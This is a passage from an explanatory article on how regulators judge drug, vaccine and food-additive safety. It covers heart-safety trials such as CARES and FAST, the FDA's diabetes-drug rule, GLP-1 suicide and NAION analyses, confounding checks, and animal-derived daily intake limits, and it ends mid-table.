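When the FDA examined the full data, it found that 462 patients on lorcaserin (7.7%) and 423 on placebo (7.1%) had developed cancer. In February 2020 it asked the company to withdraw the drug. The agency estimated one additional cancer for every 470 patients treated for a year.

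The difference in cancers was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the totals gives a relative risk of 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.24. But rats given lorcaserin had also developed tumours, the gap in cancers between the groups widened with longer treatment, and the drug produced only modest weight loss. The FDA acted on much weaker evidence of cancer than it would have needed to declare the drug safe for the heart.

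Neither saxagliptin's nor lorcaserin's heart result was wrong. Each trial tested the risk it was designed to test, and was also large and long enough to reveal a harm its planners had not set out to study. A smaller trial with the same margin might have missed the extra heart failure with saxagliptin, and a shorter one might have missed the extra cancers with lorcaserin.

### Two trials that disagree

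Febuxostat and allopurinol both treat gout by lowering uric acid in the blood. The CARES trial compared them in 6,190 people with gout and existing cardiovascular disease, mostly over two to three years. William White and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that the drugs had similar effects on a combined outcome of cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke and urgent treatment for unstable angina (worsening chest pain). The hazard ratio was 1.03, and its upper confidence limit was 1.23, within the margin of 1.3.

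Febuxostat passed its safety trial, but 134 patients taking it died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 100 on allopurinol (hazard ratio 1.34, 1.03 to 1.73). Patients on febuxostat had slightly fewer non-fatal heart attacks, which partly offset the extra deaths in the combined outcome. Deaths from all causes were also higher on febuxostat (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.47). In 2019 the FDA gave febuxostat a boxed warning and limited it to patients for whom allopurinol does not work or causes severe side effects.

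FAST, which European regulators had requested, compared the same drugs in 6,128 people in Britain, Denmark and Sweden. The margin was again 1.3, and Mackenzie and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke was 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03). This time fewer people died on febuxostat (222) than on allopurinol (263).

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in death results between FAST and CARES. The crude relative risk of death was about 0.84 in FAST, while the hazard ratio was 1.22 in CARES. If the drug's true effect were the same in both trials, their results would differ by this much only about once in 200 times.

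The trials enrolled different patients. Everyone in CARES had cardiovascular disease, compared with about a third of those in FAST, so febuxostat might be dangerous only for people who already have such disease. FAST also left out people with a very recent heart attack or stroke and those with severe heart failure.

Differences in follow-up may matter more. In CARES, 57% of patients stopped their treatment early and 45% did not complete follow-up. In FAST, only about 6% withdrew from follow-up. With so many patients missing, the extra deaths in CARES could reflect who stayed in the trial. But the missing data also weaken the trial's reassuring main result, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the deaths for this reason and still accept that result.

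FAST is the more reliable trial, and its result should carry more weight for patients like those it enrolled. It is less informative about people with severe heart disease. Britain's regulator had advised doctors to avoid febuxostat in patients with major cardiovascular disease, but in 2023 it advised them to use the drug cautiously instead.

### The record of the diabetes trials

The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs produced the largest group of safety trials. Chong's colleagues at the FDA presented nine of them in 2018. Eight tested drugs under the rule, and the ninth, TECOS, tested sitagliptin, which was already on sale when the rule began. The nine trials enrolled about 87,000 patients and followed them for roughly 250,000 person-years.

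| Trial | Drug | Patients | Hazard ratio for the main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 5,380 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16; 98% interval) |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| ELIXA | Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| EXSCEL | Exenatide | 14,752 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
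| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide | 3,297 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| CANVAS (two trials) | Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) |

The main outcome was MACE, to which TECOS and ELIXA added hospital admissions for unstable angina. Every upper limit is below 1.3, and four are below 1, which means that the drug reduced the risk in those trials. If investigators test for a benefit only when the drug has passed the safety test, the second test does not raise the overall chance of error.

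In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 3.7% of patients on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.62 (0.49 to 0.77). The drug also passed on MACE, but passing on a combined outcome does not rule out an increase in each of its components. The hazard ratio for non-fatal stroke was 1.24 (0.92 to 1.67), so the trial did not exclude a 30% increase in non-fatal strokes.

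These trials had far more data than the ones companies used to run before approval. The FDA had 40 cardiovascular events to examine when it first reviewed saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. The later trials of these drugs had 1,222, 1,302 and 621, respectively. The early data could mislead in either direction. For saxagliptin, they gave an odds ratio of 0.52, which suggested the drug nearly halved the risk, but the later trial, SAVOR-TIMI 53, found no benefit.

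The trials also revealed harms that earlier studies had missed. In SUSTAIN-6, 50 patients on semaglutide and 29 on placebo had complications of diabetic eye disease, a hazard ratio of 1.76 (1.11 to 2.78). Granger and Sharma report in *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* that canagliflozin nearly doubled the risk of amputation in CANVAS, with a hazard ratio of 1.97 (1.41 to 2.75). Per 1,000 person-years, about 3 more patients had amputations, but there were 4.6 fewer cardiovascular events. The FDA gave canagliflozin a boxed warning about amputations in 2017 and removed it in 2020, after more evidence suggested a smaller risk. EMPA-REG OUTCOME found no such increase with empagliflozin, a related drug.

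### The end of the 2008 rule

In October 2018, FDA advisers voted 10–9 to keep testing every new diabetes drug for heart risk. Despite the close vote, all of them wanted to simplify the rule and to learn about other harms, such as heart failure and kidney disease, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Some who voted no objected to the words "regardless of" a safety signal in the question. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributed the split to confusing wording, and AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes* also reported calls for adjustment on both sides.

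Most members wanted to replace the two limits of 1.8 and 1.3. Many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would require 256 events. By the earlier calculation, a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 would pass this test about 21% of the time, compared with 44% for the old first stage. This would have protected patients better when a drug went on sale, but no later trial would have caught the drugs that passed by chance.

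The FDA instead withdrew the 2008 rule in a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), and set no limit on the relative risk. It noted that none of the heart trials had found an increase in ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks and most strokes) and that some had found a reduction. In place of a limit, it recommended that companies have at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in their main trials, along with the minimum numbers of long-term, older and sicker patients described earlier. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease.

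The draft asks for 1,500 patients treated for a year, far more than companies needed before 2008. Granger and Sharma say companies then generally needed only 300 to 600 patients who had taken a drug for six months and 100 who had taken it for a year. The FDA (2020) presented the change as a way to get broader safety information before approval. A narrow majority of its advisers had voted to keep requiring companies to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new drug, but the draft requires this only when a particular concern arises.

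The FDA does not appear to have issued a final version of the guidance. It withdrew the old rule when it published the draft, so companies have been working from a document marked "Not for Implementation". This makes little practical difference because FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final, but the agency has left its replacement for a major safety policy provisional for more than six years.

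### Were the diabetes trials worth it?

Critics of the rule argue that companies spent heavily to look for a harm that none of the trials found. Granger and Sharma cite a figure of $2 billion, although that covers the whole path from discovery to approval, not just a heart trial. The rule also applied to drugs that had shown no sign of heart risk. The trials concentrated on patients with heart disease, who do not represent everyone with diabetes, a concern that some of the 2018 advisers shared.

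Eight clean results are limited evidence about the next drug. If 30% of new diabetes drugs raised the risk of heart attacks, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) that none of eight drugs would raise it. At 95% confidence, the eight results rule out only proportions above 31%. The eight drugs also belong to just three classes, and drugs within a class are similar, so the results amount to fewer than eight independent tests. The 2018 panel did not agree on whether a result for one drug should count for others in its class, and most members wanted to judge each drug separately.

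The rule may also have kept harmful drugs out of the trials. A company with worrying early data had good reason to abandon a drug before paying for a study it would probably fail. Nobody can count those decisions, so the absence of failures does not show that the rule had no effect.

Defenders of the programme mainly cite its accidental discovery that some diabetes drugs protect the heart. The committee called the rule "incredibly impactful", largely because this finding had changed treatment. Companies could win approval by lowering blood sugar, so many would have had little reason to run such large trials without the rule. This is a strong reason to have run the trials but a weaker reason to repeat them with every new drug, because once doctors know that some diabetes drugs prevent heart attacks, companies have a commercial reason to test whether theirs do too.

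It is harder to tell whether trials that meet the new minimums would detect the harms that the old trials found. Suppose a company collects exactly 4,000 patient-years of data on its drug, has a comparison group of the same size and enrols patients as sick as those in the original trials. Its chance of finding a statistically significant increase would be roughly as follows.

| Harm | Hazard ratio in the original trial | Chance of detecting it with 4,000 patient-years per group |
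|---|---|---|
| Heart failure with saxagliptin | 1.27 | 25% |
| Amputation with canagliflozin | 1.97 | 53% |
| Eye disease with semaglutide | 1.76 | 74% |

In practice the chances would be lower, because the draft allows most patients to be healthier than those in the heart trials. Dropping the fixed limit was reasonable for ischemic heart risk, where the record was good and the FDA can still demand a trial if a drug looks suspicious. The draft leaves many more moderate increases in other harms to be discovered after a drug is on sale.

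## Evidence from pooled trials and health records

The large diabetes trials each recorded dozens or hundreds of heart attacks, but some harms are so rare that any affordable trial would record only a few cases. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that withheld measles vaccine from thousands of children to see how many develop autism. In these cases regulators pool trials that companies have already run, or use health records to compare people who took a substance with people who did not.

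The FDA pooled trials and studied health records for GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (Ozempic, Wegovy), which treat diabetes and obesity by mimicking a gut hormone. In July 2023 it began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking them. Three GLP-1 products for weight loss already had a warning about this risk, based on reports from older weight-loss medicines. By January 2024 the FDA had found no link but had seen too few cases to "definitively rule out that a small risk may exist".

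Two years later, the FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove the warning. It had pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and compared 2,243,138 users of two types of drug in insurance records. The public notice reports no increased risk but gives no margin or confidence interval.

### Pooling trials with few or no events

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials. For common events, analysts usually calculate a risk ratio for each trial and average the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This method fails when one group in a trial has no events, because the ratio is then zero or infinite.

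When nobody in a group has the event, analysts often add half an event to each group, which can bias the result. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug, 500 take a placebo and nobody has the event. After the correction, the rates are 0.5 per 1,000 and 0.5 per 500, so the drug appears to halve the risk. The FDA's 91 trials also had more patients on the drugs (60,338) than on placebo (47,572), so this kind of correction could have favoured the drugs.

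The Peto method needs no correction. For each trial, analysts compare the observed number of events in the drug group, *O*, with the number expected if the drug had no effect, *E*. They also calculate the variance, *V*, which measures how much *O* would vary by chance. When events are rare, *E* is the total number of events multiplied by the drug group's share of the patients, and *V* is *E* multiplied by the placebo group's share. Three invented trials show the calculation.

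| Trial | Patients: drug, placebo | Events: drug, placebo | *E* | *O* − *E* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000, 1,000 | 2, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 2,000, 1,000 | 3, 1 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| C | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.33 | 1.39 |

The logarithm of the odds ratio is 1.33 ÷ 1.39, or 0.96, which gives an odds ratio of 2.6. Its standard error is 1/√1.39, or 0.85, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8. Trial C does not affect this estimate because it had no events to compare between the groups. By the rule of three, however, it limits the absolute risk to about 3 per 1,000 in each group. The Peto method can give misleading results if the groups are very unequal in size or the drug's effect is large.

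Two published meta-analyses give intervals for suicide-related risk with GLP-1 drugs. *Meta-analysis finds no link between GLP-1 agonist use and suicide-related events* (epocrates, 2025) reports a rate ratio of 0.76 for suicide and self-harm, with an interval of 0.48 to 1.21 that excludes increases above 21%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues pooled 25 trials in *Impact of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists on Suicide Behavior* (2025) and found a relative risk of 0.84 (0.54 to 1.32).

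The first of these limits is probably too low. The published rates imply about 33 events on the drugs and 27 on placebo. By the earlier formula, an interval based on 60 events must extend by a factor of at least 1.66 on each side of the estimate, which would put the upper limit at 1.26 or higher. Half-event corrections might explain the difference, since they add events that never happened. The search also found 144 eligible trials, but ConsultantLive's *Meta-Analysis Confirms the Unlikelihood of GLP-1 RA Raising Suicidal Risk* describes an analysis of only 27. If the other trials did not record self-harm systematically, the lack of reported cases does not show that none occurred.

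### Comparing users in insurance records

For its second analysis, the FDA used Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that keep their own records and run the same analysis on them. Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues describe the design in *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm*. They compared adults with type 2 diabetes who had just started a GLP-1 drug with adults who had just started an SGLT-2 inhibitor or a DPP-4 inhibitor, two other types of diabetes drug.

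People who take no drug would be a poor comparison group, because they may have milder diabetes and see doctors less often. Ueda, Söderling and colleagues (2024) chose SGLT-2 inhibitors as the comparison in a similar study, *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death*, because these drugs are prescribed to similar patients and have no known link with suicide. A comparison drug that prevented or caused suicide would make the ratio misleading.

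Following both groups from their first prescription avoids timing errors. If a patient starts a drug two years after diagnosis and the analyst counts those two years as time on the drug, the drug looks safer than it is, because the patient had to survive those years to receive the prescription. Ueda and colleagues suspect this kind of error in an earlier study, in which semaglutide appeared to reduce suicidal thoughts by about 70%.

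Even new users of similar drugs differ, and an analyst can adjust only for recorded differences. Kuzucan and colleagues used each patient's recorded characteristics to estimate their chance of receiving the drug they got, then weighted patients by the inverse of that chance. A patient who had a 25% chance of receiving a GLP-1 drug and did receive one counts as four people. After weighting, the groups should be similar in those characteristics.

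Adjustment can nearly eliminate an apparent increase in risk. HealthDay's *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use Not Linked to Increased Suicide Risk* describes a study by Samantha Shapiro and colleagues. GLP-1 users had 2.08 times the rate of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide of DPP-4 inhibitor users before adjustment, and 1.02 times the rate afterwards. Compared with SGLT-2 inhibitor users, the ratio fell from 1.60 to 0.91. The unadjusted ratio was lower in this comparison because SGLT-2 inhibitors were the better-matched drug.

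The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives the intervals that the FDA's notice omits. The table lists them with the other evidence.

| Evidence | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | Increases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, against SGLT-2 inhibitors | Self-harm | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.08) | Above 8% |
| Sentinel, against DPP-4 inhibitors | Self-harm | 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07) | Above 7% |
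| Trials in the epocrates summary | Suicide or self-harm | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.21) | Above 21% |
| Chen and colleagues, 25 trials | Suicidal behaviour | 0.84 (0.54 to 1.32) | Above 32% |
| Sweden and Denmark, against SGLT-2 inhibitors | Death by suicide | 1.25 (0.83 to 1.88) | Above 88% |

In Sentinel, the adjusted rate of self-harm with SGLT-2 inhibitors was 1.22 per 1,000 person-years, so an 8% increase would mean about 1 extra case per 10,000 person-years. For death by suicide, the upper limit is much higher as a ratio but not in absolute terms. Ueda and colleagues counted 77 suicides among users of GLP-1 drugs and 71 among users of SGLT-2 inhibitors, and their upper limit corresponds to 1.6 extra suicides per 10,000 person-years.

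Sentinel's narrow intervals apply to people with type 2 diabetes, but the FDA removed the warning from weight-loss products. For people with obesity and no diabetes, Sentinel reported how often self-harm occurred among new users of GLP-1 drugs or other weight-loss drugs but did not formally compare the risks. Insurance records also miss suicidal thoughts that patients never mention to a doctor. For weight-loss patients, the case for removal therefore depends mainly on the trials, many of which excluded people at high risk of suicide. Removing the warning was still reasonable, because it had come from experience with other drugs and neither method found an increase.

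### A new warning for the same drugs

On November 9, 2026, the FDA (2026) required a different warning on all GLP-1 drugs, this time about NAION, a rare loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can cause permanent vision loss in one eye. The signal came from a 2024 study at a specialist eye clinic, where patients with diabetes who took semaglutide had 4.28 times the risk of those on other diabetes drugs (1.62 to 11.29). Patients at such a clinic are not typical of all who take the drug, so the FDA again pooled trials and searched Sentinel.

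Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that there were only 15 probable cases of NAION among 134,253 patients in 126 trials. Ten were in patients on GLP-1 drugs (6.4 per 100,000 person-years) and five were in the comparison groups (3.8 per 100,000 person-years). A rough calculation gives a rate ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 0.6 to 4.9, so the trials could not rule out a reduction in risk or a fourfold increase.

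*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) shows how much such results depend on which cases analysts count. One meta-analysis found 8 cases on the drugs and 4 in the comparison groups, with none in 64 of its 69 trials. Another, covering semaglutide and liraglutide, confirmed 3 cases on the drugs and 5 on placebo. A third included only some of those semaglutide trials but counted more cases and found almost four times the risk.

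In Sentinel, the hazard ratio was 1.19 (0.91 to 1.54) against SGLT-2 inhibitors and 1.43 (1.02 to 2.01) against DPP-4 inhibitors. Only the second is statistically significant. The recorded rates, 26 to 32 per 100,000 person-years, were several times those in the trials. Trial patients may have been at lower risk, and some of the recorded cases may have been other eye conditions. If four in five recorded cases in the comparison group were other conditions, and those conditions were equally common in both groups, a true ratio of 3 would appear as 1.4.

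The FDA added one warning and removed another, although the possible increases in risk were similar in size. The estimate of 1.43 means about 11 extra cases of NAION per 100,000 person-years, while the self-harm data could not exclude about 10 extra cases per 100,000. However, the NAION estimates were above 1 and the self-harm estimates were below it. FDA labelling rules require reasonable evidence, but not proof, that a drug causes a harm before a warning is added. Neither decision used a margin, so the notices don't show how large an increase the agency would have accepted.

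### How much confounding it would take

A confounder is a characteristic that affects both who takes a substance and who suffers the harm. Diabetes and high blood pressure, for example, are common among GLP-1 users and also raise the risk of NAION. Analysts can use weighting to adjust for confounders that are measured well in the records. For the rest, they can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result.

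For a ratio *R* above 1, the E-value is *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)). To explain the whole ratio, a confounder would have to be associated with both the substance and the harm by ratios at least this large.

| Observed ratio | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 19.5 |

Many ordinary characteristics, such as smoking or poverty, could produce an association of 1.4, but few could produce one of 19.5. A confounder can also hide an increase. Ueda and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor with associations of 1.7 could have hidden a statistically significant increase in suicide among GLP-1 users.

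Another check uses a negative control, an outcome that the substance cannot affect. Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one in a 2006 study of flu vaccine in 72,527 Americans aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people died at a little over half the rate of unvaccinated people. But before the season, when the vaccine could not have prevented flu deaths, they died at only 39% of the unvaccinated rate (33% to 47%). Healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, so a comparison like this could make even a harmful vaccine look protective.

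A negative control that shows no difference is reassuring only if it shares the confounders of the harm being studied. Broken legs would be a poor control for a study of autism, because the family traits that affect an autism diagnosis may have little to do with accidents.

### Siblings, acetaminophen and autism

Siblings share a home and many of their genes, so comparing them can remove unmeasured confounders. Suppose half of mothers have an inherited trait that raises their children's risk of autism from 1% to 2%, and that 60% of these mothers take a harmless painkiller in pregnancy, compared with 40% of the others. Autism will then affect 1.6% of exposed children and 1.4% of unexposed children, a ratio of 1.14. Among siblings whose mother took the painkiller in only one pregnancy, the ratio will be 1.

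Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues made this comparison for acetaminophen (paracetamol, the painkiller in Tylenol) in *JAMA* in 2024, using records of 2.48 million Swedish children. In the whole population, exposed children had a slightly higher rate of autism, with a hazard ratio of 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08). Among siblings, the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04), an interval that excludes an increase above 4%. About 13 in 1,000 unexposed children had an autism diagnosis by age ten, so a 4% increase would add about 1 case per 2,000 children.

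In September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid the drug, and the FDA began changing its label to mention a possible link with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The FDA's letter to doctors acknowledged that "a causal relationship has not been established". The European Medicines Agency said the same week that it saw no reason to change its advice. Supporters of the new label cited a 2025 review by Diddier Prada and colleagues, in which 27 of 46 studies linked the drug to autism, ADHD or other developmental problems. Counting studies does not correct for a confounder that most of them share, such as the fever or pain for which women took the drug.

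The main objection to the Swedish study is that its records missed most users. Only 7.5% of the children counted as exposed, while surveys elsewhere find that about half of pregnant women take acetaminophen. If half of the Swedish mothers did, about 46% of the children counted as unexposed were in fact exposed, and the true upper limit would be about 1.08 instead of 1.04. The problem is worse among siblings, because a woman who takes the drug in one pregnancy probably takes it in others. If 80% of the siblings counted as unexposed were exposed, the limit would rise to 1.24.

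The sibling result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but a limit of 4% is too optimistic. Later work has not changed this conclusion much. In January 2026, Francesco D'Antonio and colleagues published a pooled analysis of sibling comparisons in a *Lancet* journal and found an odds ratio for autism of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03). The Swedish study dominates that estimate, so the pooled result has much the same weakness. The evidence does not support the claim that acetaminophen is an important cause of autism, and untreated fever in pregnancy carries its own risks.

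### Testing vaccines as the data accumulate

Millions of people may receive a new vaccine within months, so safety researchers cannot wait years for a study to finish. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations, can analyse new records every week.

If analysts test accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% level, a harmless vaccine has about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. With 50 tests, the chance is about 32%. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues devised a test that keeps the total at 5%. After each new batch of data, analysts compare the number of cases observed, *c*, with the number expected, *μ*:

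*c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

They calculate this only when *c* is larger than *μ*, and a value above a threshold set in advance produces a signal. If monitoring will continue until there are 10 expected cases, the threshold is about 3.47. With 2 expected cases, 6 observed cases give a value of 2.59 and 7 give 3.77, so the seventh case produces the signal. In a single test at the 5% level, 6 cases would have been enough.

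This method detected a modest harm from the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine. Nicola Klein and colleagues reported in *Pediatrics* in 2010 that it caused about twice as many fever-related seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination as giving the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) and chickenpox vaccines separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Confounding was less of a concern than usual because all the children were vaccinated against the same diseases and the seizures clustered in a few days.

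Klein and colleagues compared people 1 to 21 days after a Covid-19 vaccine dose with people 22 to 42 days after one. Both groups had chosen to be vaccinated, so the healthy habits that biased the flu studies mattered less. After 11.8 million doses, the ratio for heart attacks was 1.02 (0.89 to 1.18), which excluded a short-term increase above 18%. This comparison cannot detect an increase in risk that stays constant for all six weeks.

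None of the 23 outcomes crossed the threshold for a signal, even though one harm was real. When the researchers analyzed people aged 12 to 39 separately, heart inflammation was almost ten times as common in the first week as in the later period, or about 6 extra cases per million doses. The main test also included older people and two more weeks, which diluted the increase. The absence of a signal is therefore weaker evidence than an interval estimate of the risk for the people and period most likely to be affected.

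### The Danish vaccine cohorts

In a 2019 study of the MMR vaccine and autism in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. About 5% of the children never received the vaccine, and 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The hazard ratio for vaccinated children was 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02), which excludes an increase above 2%, or about 3 extra diagnoses per 100,000 children a year.

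The upper limit also restricts how much harm the average could hide in a small group of vulnerable children, a possibility critics have raised. At a ratio of 1.02, the vaccine would account for only about 1 in 50 cases among vaccinated children. The researchers also found no increase among children with an autistic brother or sister. A more serious concern is that parents who notice early signs of autism may refuse the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. If this bias had lowered the ratio by 7%, the corrected upper limit would be about 1.10. The CDC nevertheless rewrote its website in November 2025 to state that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism.

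In July 2025, the same journal published a study by Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues on aluminium salts, which many vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. It covered 50 chronic conditions in 1.2 million children born between 1997 and 2018. Nearly all the children had received some aluminium, so the researchers compared larger and smaller amounts and reported hazard ratios per additional milligram received by the age of two. The typical total was 3 milligrams, so if each milligram multiplies the risk equally, the limit for a typical child is the published per-milligram limit cubed.

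| Conditions | Hazard ratio per milligram (95% interval) | Upper limit for 3 milligrams |
|---|---|---|
| Autoimmune | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 1.06 |
| Allergic | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) | 1.03 |
| Neurodevelopmental, including autism and ADHD | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) | 0.91 |

Aluminium is unlikely to protect children from autism or ADHD, so the result in the bottom row suggests that children who received less of it differed in some other way. If this bias lowered the ratio by 7% per milligram, correcting for it would raise the upper limit for 3 milligrams from 0.91 to about 1.13. The limits for individual conditions are also looser. The researchers could exclude increases of 10% or 30% per milligram for most of them, but not for the rarest.

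Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, demanded in August 2025 that the journal retract the study, but the journal refused. Kennedy objected that the study had no unvaccinated control group and left out children who died before the age of two. Hviid replied that only about 2% of Danish children are unvaccinated, too few for a useful comparison. Leaving out early deaths probably made little difference, since most infant deaths in Denmark occur in the first month and the first routine vaccine comes at three months.

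The lack of an unvaccinated group limits the study, though less than Kennedy suggested. Comparing doses should reveal any harm that increases with the dose, but it would miss harm caused entirely by the smallest dose. Critics also noted that the main analysis followed children only to age five, before many are diagnosed with autism or ADHD. The researchers extended the follow-up to age eight and found similar results.

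### Can records settle a small risk?

Fleming argues that health records can reveal a tenfold increase in risk but cannot reliably distinguish no increase from one of 1.1 to 2 times. The case of denosumab, a bone drug, supports the first claim. FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence* lists a boxed warning that the agency added because Medicare records showed that the drug caused dangerously low calcium in patients with advanced kidney disease. In a published analysis of patients on dialysis, 41% of those taking denosumab developed severe low calcium within 12 weeks, compared with 2% of those taking older bone drugs, a twentyfold difference that no plausible confounder could explain.

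The doubling of seizures after the combined vaccine shows that the second part is too sweeping. Before the CAROLINA trial reported its results, Elisabetta Patorno and colleagues used insurance data to predict how two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride, would compare on major cardiovascular events. Their hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05), and the trial's was 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14). Both confidence intervals exclude a 15% increase in risk with linagliptin.

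Results were less favourable in a broader test, in which Shirley Wang and colleagues used insurance records to imitate 32 randomised trials (*JAMA*, 2023). In about a third of cases, the estimate from the records fell outside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Agreement was much better for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely, with similar patients, treatments and outcomes. Some of the disagreement was due to chance rather than bias.

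Health records can therefore support a limit of perhaps 1.3 when the comparison drug is well chosen, the harm is reliably recorded and the negative controls show no difference. A limit of 1.05 or 1.1 needs more caution, because even weak confounding could shift the estimate by that much, and adding patients narrows the confidence interval without reducing the confounding.

Regulators sometimes act on a suspected risk even when studies of health records find no increase in it. Sentinel studies of montelukast, an asthma drug, found no increase in the psychiatric problems they examined. The FDA still strengthened its warning about changes in mood and behaviour in 2020, because it also had case reports, including suicides, and many patients with hay fever could use other treatments.

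## Evidence when people cannot be dosed

Nobody can ethically give thousands of people a pesticide for two years to see whether it causes cancer, and health records rarely show how much of a food additive each person has eaten. Regulators therefore judge additives, pesticides and industrial chemicals mostly from studies of animals given far higher doses than people receive. They must extrapolate from animals to people and from high doses to low ones.

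### From an animal study to a daily limit

The standard tests range from giving an animal a single dose to dosing it for most of its life. The National Academies' *Animal and In Vitro Toxicity Testing* describes the usual designs. Except in single-dose tests, researchers generally compare at least three dose groups with an untreated control group.

| Test | Usual animals per dose | Main purpose |
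|---|---|---|
| Single dose | One at a time | Estimate the lethal dose |
| 28 days | 10 rats | Find the organs affected |
| 90 days | 20 rodents or 8 dogs | Find organ damage and choose doses for longer tests |
| One year | 40 rats or 8 dogs | Find damage that builds up |
| Two years (rats) or 18 months (mice) | 100 | Find cancers |
| Reproduction and development | At least 20 litters | Find infertility and birth defects |

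The highest dose should cause signs of toxicity without shortening the animals' lives, and the lowest should cause no harm. Toxicologists take from each study the highest dose at which they saw no harmful effect, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). They divide it by an uncertainty factor to get an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The usual factor is 100, which is 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

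Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2025), in *Re‐evaluation of neotame (E 961) as food additive*, applied this method to an artificial sweetener for EFSA. The old limit came from a one-year study in dogs, in which higher doses raised the level of a liver enzyme in the blood. The NOAEL was 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so the daily limit was 200 ÷ 100, or 2 milligrams per kilogram. Castle and colleagues decided that the enzyme change was not harmful, because the dogs had no other sign of liver damage. They based the new limit on one-year and two-year studies in rats, which had shown no harm at the highest dose, 1,000 milligrams per kilogram, so the new limit is 1,000 ÷ 100, or 10 milligrams per kilogram.

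For a 60-kilogram adult, the limit rose from 120 to 600 milligrams a day. The panel raised it because it had changed its mind about one enzyme, not because manufacturers had supplied new toxicity data. Neotame releases small amounts of methanol, which the body turns into formaldehyde, so the panel also checked that the higher limit would not raise formaldehyde in the blood beyond its normal variation. Even toddlers who consume a lot of neotame get about 0.16 milligrams per kilogram a day, roughly a sixtieth of the new limit.

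Committees can also interpret the same study differently. According to *Re‐evaluation of oxidised soya bean oil interacted with mono‐ and diglycerides*, a European committee took a NOAEL of 2,500 from a long-term rat study of this additive and divided it by 100. An international committee took 6,000 from the same study and divided it by 200. Their limits, 25 and 30, were close only because the international committee also used a larger factor.

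Aspartame's limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram comes from a NOAEL of 4,000. *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame* lists 16 studies that reported harm at or below that dose and calls EFSA's choice unjustifiable. The list alone does not prove that the NOAEL is wrong, because a NOAEL also depends on which studies the experts consider reliable.

### Why a smaller study can give a higher limit

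Suppose a substance damages the livers of 5% of rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram, 20% at 300 and 60% at 1,000, and untreated rats never have this damage. With 10 rats per group, at least 4 in a dose group must have liver damage for the increase to be statistically significant (one-sided test at the 5% level). With 50 rats per group, 5 are enough.

| Dose (mg/kg) | Rats truly harmed | Chance of a significant result, 10 rats per group | Chance, 50 rats per group |
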